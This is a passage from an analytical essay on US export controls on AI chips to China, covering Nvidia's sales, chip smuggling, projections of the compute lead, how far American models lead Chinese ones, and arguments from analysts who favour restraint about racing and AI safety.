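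Estevez's "nothing" goes too far. Even Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, which doubts that Washington can keep China dependent on American technology, says the Biden controls "turbocharged" the self-reliance drive. While Nvidia could sell its best chips in China, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy worse ones from Huawei. The controls gave Huawei those customers, but they also denied Chinese factories the machines needed to make chips for them. So whether Huang is right depends on how many chips China has managed to make.

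### What each side stood to gain

Nvidia had the most obvious interest. Its annual report shows about $17 billion in revenue from China in the fiscal year ending in January 2025, about 13 percent of its total. TipRanks, citing Bloomberg, reported that Oracle feared its planned $6.5 billion data centre investment in Malaysia would exceed the 7 percent limit on computing power in any one middle-tier country.

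Microsoft's position was more mixed, since Smith wanted the government to drop the quotas but keep the security standards. A company of Microsoft's size could meet those standards more easily than a small competitor. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the scheme for universal validated end users seemed designed to create a "global oligopoly" of large cloud providers. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published in the research firm SemiAnalysis's newsletter, refers to the split in its subtitle, "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears".

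Anthropic, on the other side, competes with Chinese developers. Chhabra openly told ChinaTalk that American hardware should not power Chinese data centres, either to help them reach the frontier or "to compete with U.S. companies". Anthropic also buys enormous numbers of chips, so it benefits when fewer rivals can bid for them. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the company was still pressing for tighter controls in July 2026.

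### What Washington did next

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. It told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

The Trump administration's policy on sales to China changed direction more than once. In the spring of 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weakened chip designed to fit the 2023 limits. It relented about three months later, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* (2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made essentially the same argument as Huang, that the sales would deprive Huawei of business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal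 of China Chip Curbs* (2025). In August the government agreed to take 15 percent of the revenue, an arrangement that analysts told Fortune (2025) had come out of trade negotiations with Beijing. Sullivan objected, telling The Wire China (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation".

In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP is therefore about 15,800, more than three times the limit BIS set in 2022 and nearly seven times the H20's. Nvidia was by then selling a newer generation, so Washington was letting China buy chips a generation old, much as it had under the sliding scale.

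In 2022 Sullivan organised a classified exercise in the White House Situation Room that explored how an AI arms race with China might go, including trade wars and real wars. He has acknowledged that it did not consider a rollback of export controls, according to The Verge's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*. The omission was serious because the case for the critical window assumed that the United States would keep the controls in place for years. But they were agency regulations, so the next president could loosen them without asking Congress.

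The US government moved back towards tighter controls in the second half of 2026. In August BIS was studying how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). On November 16 it issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical exports (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). Rhodium Group says the rule also added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of smuggling, mostly in Southeast Asia, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Sullivan had said 22 months earlier that the AI Diffusion Rule would help close this gap.

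The rule came out during a scandal at Nvidia. Huang had resigned that month at the board's request, after leaks about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. On November 23 the board decided that he posed no national security risk and reinstated him (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The same day the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List.

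### How many chips does China have?

China still makes few AI chips, and they are much weaker than Nvidia's. In a piece for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, David Feith writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He adds that Huawei's latest, the Ascend 950PR, still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

Sullivan told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that China produces only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He probably meant computing power. If Huawei's chips are a fifth to an eighth as powerful as Nvidia's, Huawei would need to make 20 to 32 percent as many chips to reach 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations had also projected 4 percent for Huawei in 2026.

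The council expected Huawei's share to fall to 2 percent in 2027, even though it assumed that Huawei's output would grow fivefold in two years. If Huawei's chips stay roughly as powerful as they are, Nvidia's output would have to grow about twelvefold for that to happen. The forecast therefore depends heavily on Nvidia's growth, and if that slows, Huawei's share will be higher than forecast even without a breakthrough in China.

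Chinese sources don't dispute the shortage. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, increased its capacity by about 10 percent in the year to September. That figure covers chips of every kind, and an industry analyst in the article names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. The same article partly supports Huang. Shipments of the H200 had halted by then, and another analyst said a long halt could speed up the shift to domestic chips, which can already handle many of the tasks involved in running finished models. On this evidence, the controls have helped Huawei find customers, but it can't yet make enough advanced chips to come close to matching Nvidia.

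### Smuggling and remote access

Sullivan said that smuggling and remote access raise China's effective share from 4 percent to closer to 40 percent. If both percentages compare China with Nvidia, about nine-tenths of the compute available to Chinese companies comes from outside China's own chip industry.

There is independent evidence of large-scale smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that is 750,000 to a million chips, at least 15 times the number of H100s in a middle country's three-year quota.

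Some of their evidence comes from customs records. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records its first destination, so a server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but the servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, has a larger estimate that rests partly on private sources, but anyone can check the customs figures.

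The industry's worst mistake was about smuggling. In January 2025 Glueck called worries about diversion "unfounded", arguing that companies tightly controlled their supply chains. His claim that nobody could secretly remove large numbers of chips from American cloud companies' own data centres was more plausible, since much of the suspect trade went through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. But that trade also supports the Biden officials' case, because they had designed the quotas and reporting requirements to track chips in third countries.

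The November rule is already having some effect. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But the rule leaves at least one large gap. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

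### The compute lead up to 2030

Estimates of the compute lead vary widely because they measure different things. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, modelled only the new computing power each country would acquire in 2026. It found that the United States would gain 31 times as much as China without chip exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much if Washington approved the B30A, a more advanced Nvidia chip than the H200. If other American companies also sold comparable chips, China could gain slightly more than the United States. By this estimate, US export decisions mattered far more in 2026 than Huawei's output.

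Rhodium Group compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and projects the ratio to 2030 under two policies. In the first, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. In the second, Washington strictly enforces its limits on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

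| US policy | Compute lead in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group treats the growth of Chinese production as independent of American policy, but Huang argues that strict controls cause it. If he is entirely right, production grows fast under strict enforcement and slowly if Chinese companies can rent American chips. By the table's figures, the lead in 2030 is then five times under either policy, and strict enforcement still gives the larger lead in 2027. If he is wrong and production grows slowly whatever Washington does, the lead in 2030 is 17 times under strict enforcement and five times if Chinese companies can rent American chips.

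Huang's case looks better for the period after 2030. If China had a large chip industry of its own by then, it could keep closing the gap, and American controls would no longer have much effect. If it still rented its chips, it would depend on American suppliers, which would have earned several more years of revenue. His argument is therefore more persuasive to someone who thinks AI will matter most in the 2030s than to someone who expects the next few years to be decisive.

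Both projections also assume that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated remote access, which it had barely begun to do by December 2026. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep changing.

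## Why did analysts who favour restraint doubt that a short lead is decisive?

A compute lead is useful only if it keeps American models ahead and if being some months ahead makes a difference. Several critics of Biden's policy doubted that being some months ahead would matter. Some, such as Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that promotes restraint, believe the United States should limit confrontation and not seek primacy over its rivals. Others share some of the restrainers' arguments but not their wider outlook. Alvin Graylin is a technology executive who spent 35 years helping American companies build businesses in China, Paul Triolo advises companies on China as a partner in a consultancy, and Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist.

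### How far ahead are American models?

The senior official who quoted a range of six to 18 months in January 2025 did not explain how it was calculated. Sullivan and Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also gave figures without explaining how they reached them. Better measurements now exist. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July.

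| Period | Source | Model lead | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Senior official | 6 to 18 months | Range of others' estimates |
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Index of many benchmarks |
| Spring 2026 | Graylin | 2 to 3 months | Not given |
| April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months | 16 benchmarks, with trend lines for each country |
| June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months | Time between GLM-5.2's release and that of the American model it most resembled |
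| October 2026 | Sullivan | About 6 months | Not given |

CAISI rates AI models as if they were students answering exam questions. It estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, together from the results. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that gives 50 percent when ability and difficulty are equal. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success, so a 460-point lead means about 14 times. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

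Graylin put the American lead at two to three months and CAISI put it at eight in the same spring, and the choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, its model matched American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's, which included unpublished tests, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Developers can train on published tests, even by accident, and good models now score too similarly on the easier ones to be told apart. DeepSeek's model got 97 percent on one set of school mathematics problems, against 100 for GPT-5.5, but on an unpublished programming test it got 44 percent against 78. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

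The length of the lead also depends on how it is calculated, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. The gap is three months counting from the July model, nine counting from the January model, and six if one assumes that American scores rose in a straight line between the two. A difference in scores doesn't convert directly into time. Stanford's AI Index reported that the gap had "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026).

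Chinese models have since come closer on some tests. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 on an index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But three months earlier its predecessor, Kimi K3, had performed "significantly below" the newest leading models at hacking, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The gap could also widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a gap of up to nine months and attributes it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

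Six months is a fair central estimate of the lead in late 2026. This is at the bottom of the official range from January 2025, but the lead may not have shrunk. Epoch AI puts the average lead since 2023 at only seven months, so the top of the official range may have been too high.

### What a lead of months would settle

While officials and hawks worried about how short the lead was, Graylin and Triolo thought such a lead was not worth much. In January 2025 they wrote in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* that the belief in an American victory rested mostly on an early advantage in compute and on scaling laws.

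In his later essay, Graylin mainly attacks the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a durable and possibly permanent lead for whoever first builds artificial general intelligence. He argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors will replicate whatever the leader builds. He points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Software is also much harder to guard than fissile material, and he cites reports that unauthorised people had already gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. Even a country that got far ahead would have to use its advantage in an all-out surprise attack before the other side caught up, and the retaliation would be devastating for both.

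Graylin is right that rivals copy quickly, but copying hasn't ended the American lead. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese developers reach each level some months later, and by then American developers have advanced further.

A country may not be able to use such a lead. Graylin says that the US military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for its most sensitive work, and that recent operations against Iran reportedly relied on a model 20 months old. If America invents something six months before China but takes 12 months to approve it, China can field it first by approving its own version in less than six months. Sullivan had given a similar warning about slow adoption in October 2024.

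On the other hand, models can improve a great deal in a few months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of an American model released four months earlier. But on a test of writing working attacks on a web browser's code, GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, against 57 percent for a preview version of Mythos. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put Kimi K3 about six months behind and wrote that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now." A lead measured in months can therefore shrink while the gap in capability stays the same or grows.

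### Spreading AI through the economy

Ding's argument would apply even to a lead of several years. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries have gained lasting power from general-purpose technologies more by spreading them through the whole economy than by inventing them first. Germany led in some of the most advanced industries of the late 19th century, such as chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead because it had enough ordinary engineers to bring machine-made, interchangeable parts into one industry after another.

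Graylin applies the idea to AI and concludes that China is playing the better game. American companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence, while Chinese ones deploy "good enough" AI on a massive scale. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. He adds that Chinese developers charge about a tenth as much as American ones for models that are nearly as good.

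These figures are a weak guide to economic benefit. A download doesn't show that anyone used the model for useful work, and a factory can install robots without any recent AI. Ding has argued that China is much worse at spreading new technology than at producing it, so his theory gives Americans some grounds for confidence. The theory also doesn't clearly count against chip controls, because running models for hundreds of millions of people takes chips, and a shortage of them slows China's adoption of AI as well as its research.

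The technologies in Ding's historical cases also took decades to spread, so an early lead of a few months mattered little. AI could differ if it first transformed one small industry, AI research itself.

### If AI does the research

AI companies already use their models to write code and improve chips. In full recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group thinks this is not yet possible but "may be nearing", and says the central dispute is whether it would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls hold that the United States has a limited window to use its compute lead. Jensen Huang and others see self-improvement as another step in normal development.

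Suppose AI makes an American developer's research four times as fast from January, and a Chinese rival reaches the same point in July. By July the American developer has done two years' work at the old pace. If the rival then also works four times as fast, it does the same work in six months and remains six months behind. If it has less compute and works only twice as fast, it needs a year, and the lead doubles.

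Self-improvement by itself makes each month of the lead worth more but doesn't lengthen it. The lead grows only if the follower improves more slowly, which is why people who expect self-improvement care so much about compute. Their argument is the best answer to Graylin, because his examples all come from a period when people did most of the research and followers could keep pace.

The argument still assumes that the follower has to repeat the research and that progress will continue. If the follower can steal the model weights or learn enough through distillation, it skips most of the two years' work, and the leader gains little from its faster research. A plateau would also let the follower catch up. Sullivan treats both assumptions as open questions. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs* in early 2026, he and Tal Feldman organised their strategy around three uncertainties: whether AI will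 advance to superintelligence, how easily rivals can copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier.

### Did the yard stay small?

The critics also thought Washington was giving up too much for its lead. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, accepted the need for some technology restrictions. But within weeks of the first rule, he called it "disproportionate" and a "form of economic containment" in *Foreign Policy*, according to Geopolitical Economy Report, a website hostile to US foreign policy.

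Werner made the restrainers' fullest case in 2023, in the Quincy Institute's *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations*. He argued that competitors share a space in which the loser can compete again, whereas exclusion removes one side entirely, which a strong country will not accept in an industry it considers vital. He expected the restrictions to keep growing, because every control leaves gaps and "the process of exclusion demands ever more exclusion". He rejected Xi Jinping's charge that America was pursuing "comprehensive containment", because he thought the measures were targeted, but he also thought they aimed to hold China in "permanent subordination".

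His prediction was a good one, since the rules of 2023, January 2025 and November 2026 were all attempts to close gaps in earlier controls. The word "permanent" is less accurate, since Chhabra expected the advantage to be temporary.

Most of those additions blocked new routes to the same AI chips, which in the slogan's terms raised the fence. The yard also grew, as Klumpp and Hensing (2024) show in *“As Large of a Lead as Possible”?*, a case study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. By the end of 2024 the administration had restricted American investment in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology, and had proposed to keep Chinese software and hardware out of internet-connected cars. Klumpp and Hensing conclude that "as large of a lead as possible" describes the policy better than "small yard, high fence". A policy of maximum advantage can't be very selective, because almost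 any Chinese progress is a reason for another control.

Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that the controls covered too much from the start. The 2022 rule set its threshold for logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres, when leading manufacturers had already moved on to 7 and 5. BIS had some reason for this, since a factory that has mastered 14 nanometres is well on its way to 7. Triolo also complains that nobody compared the costs and benefits of the 2022 controls beforehand, and that officials still can't say how much the controls have slowed China or what America gained.

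Klumpp and Hensing agree about the costs. They cite a New York Federal Reserve estimate that the controls reduced the market value of affected American companies by $130 billion. On innovation, however, they cite a CSIS analysis showing that companies affected by the 2022 controls increased their research spending by 68 percent, against 27 percent for others.

Klumpp and Hensing accept much of the criticism, but judge that the policy widened the American lead "at least temporarily" and is "fundamentally justifiable" from a US standpoint. Critics such as the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss think that some interdependence deters war because it gives China something to lose. Klumpp and Hensing doubt that the threat of sanctions would stop Beijing from attacking Taiwan, and think it safer to deny China the technology in advance. They add that the leverage would not have lasted, because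 China was determined to end its dependence anyway. They also warn that the evidence is "far too patchy" to say conclusively whether the policy made America safer.

China's retaliation has become more damaging since Werner wrote. In 2023 he found Beijing's response restrained, mainly export limits on two metals, a partial ban on the American chipmaker Micron, and regulatory obstacles for Western companies. In December 2024, just after a new round of US controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earth elements and for magnets, which American missile guidance systems need. Triolo blames the chip controls for the licensing rules too, but China introduced them two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so Biden's policy can be only part of the explanation.

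### Racing and safety

Analysts who favour restraint also worry that talk of a race makes it harder to agree on safety. Robert Wright, a journalist in this camp, has long argued this in his *Nonzero* newsletter. Babic and Wong (2026), who have no particular attachment to restraint, make the same point in *Fortune* using a game called the stag hunt. They say that AI competition resembles this game more than a race, and that poor communication could lead either side to exaggerate the threat or deploy AI recklessly.

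In Graylin's version of the stag hunt, two hunters who cooperate catch a stag that feeds both for a month. A hunter who goes after hares alone gets food for a week, and one who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. If a month is four weeks, a hunter who cooperates can expect four weeks' food multiplied by the probability that the other also cooperates, so cooperation is the better choice when that probability is above 25 percent. The threshold would rise to 75 percent if hunting alone brought three weeks' food, and cooperation would never be the better choice if it brought more than four.

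Someone who believes a short lead is decisive expects an enormous reward for going alone, and so has little reason to cooperate. The argument about safety therefore depends on how much the lead is worth. Graylin partly accepts this. He thinks the stag hunt fits commercial AI, but that national security is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat.

The effect on American politics is easier to see. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Trump rescinded Biden's basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies, and that his administration's later plan, titled "Winning the Race", called for removing barriers to innovation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the safety rules now under discussion would affect the race by only 1 or 2 percent. If that is right, competition with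 China is a poor reason to cut safety requirements.

Rhodium Group explains that supporters of tight controls also think that, if AI is dangerous enough that its development should be slowed, America can safely slow down only if China does too. On this view, controls on chips make caution possible. This argument holds only if the leader uses its lead to be careful, and companies that fear their American rivals may not do so.

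Biden's diplomacy offers some evidence for each side. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that the American approach is "upending any progress" towards a global framework for AI safety. Yet US and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risks in May 2024, after both rounds of chip controls. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the results were modest. The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement, and the Chinese delegation used it to complain about US technology restrictions. The nuclear agreement stated a principle but included no way to check compliance.

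The Biden team meant to combine "vigorous competition" with restraint in the narrower sense of avoiding war, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Sullivan has continued to defend this combination, which he calls "managed competition", since leaving office. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said at Harvard in October 2026 that perhaps the most important race was "avoiding a race to the bottom", in which each country is so intent on winning that neither takes the necessary steps on safety. He also rejected Senator Ted Cruz's view that American killer robots would be better than Chinese ones.

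Sullivan has come to share much of the safety concern of analysts who favour restraint, without giving up the goal of staying ahead. He didn't think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", but he expected the two governments would eventually have to negotiate.
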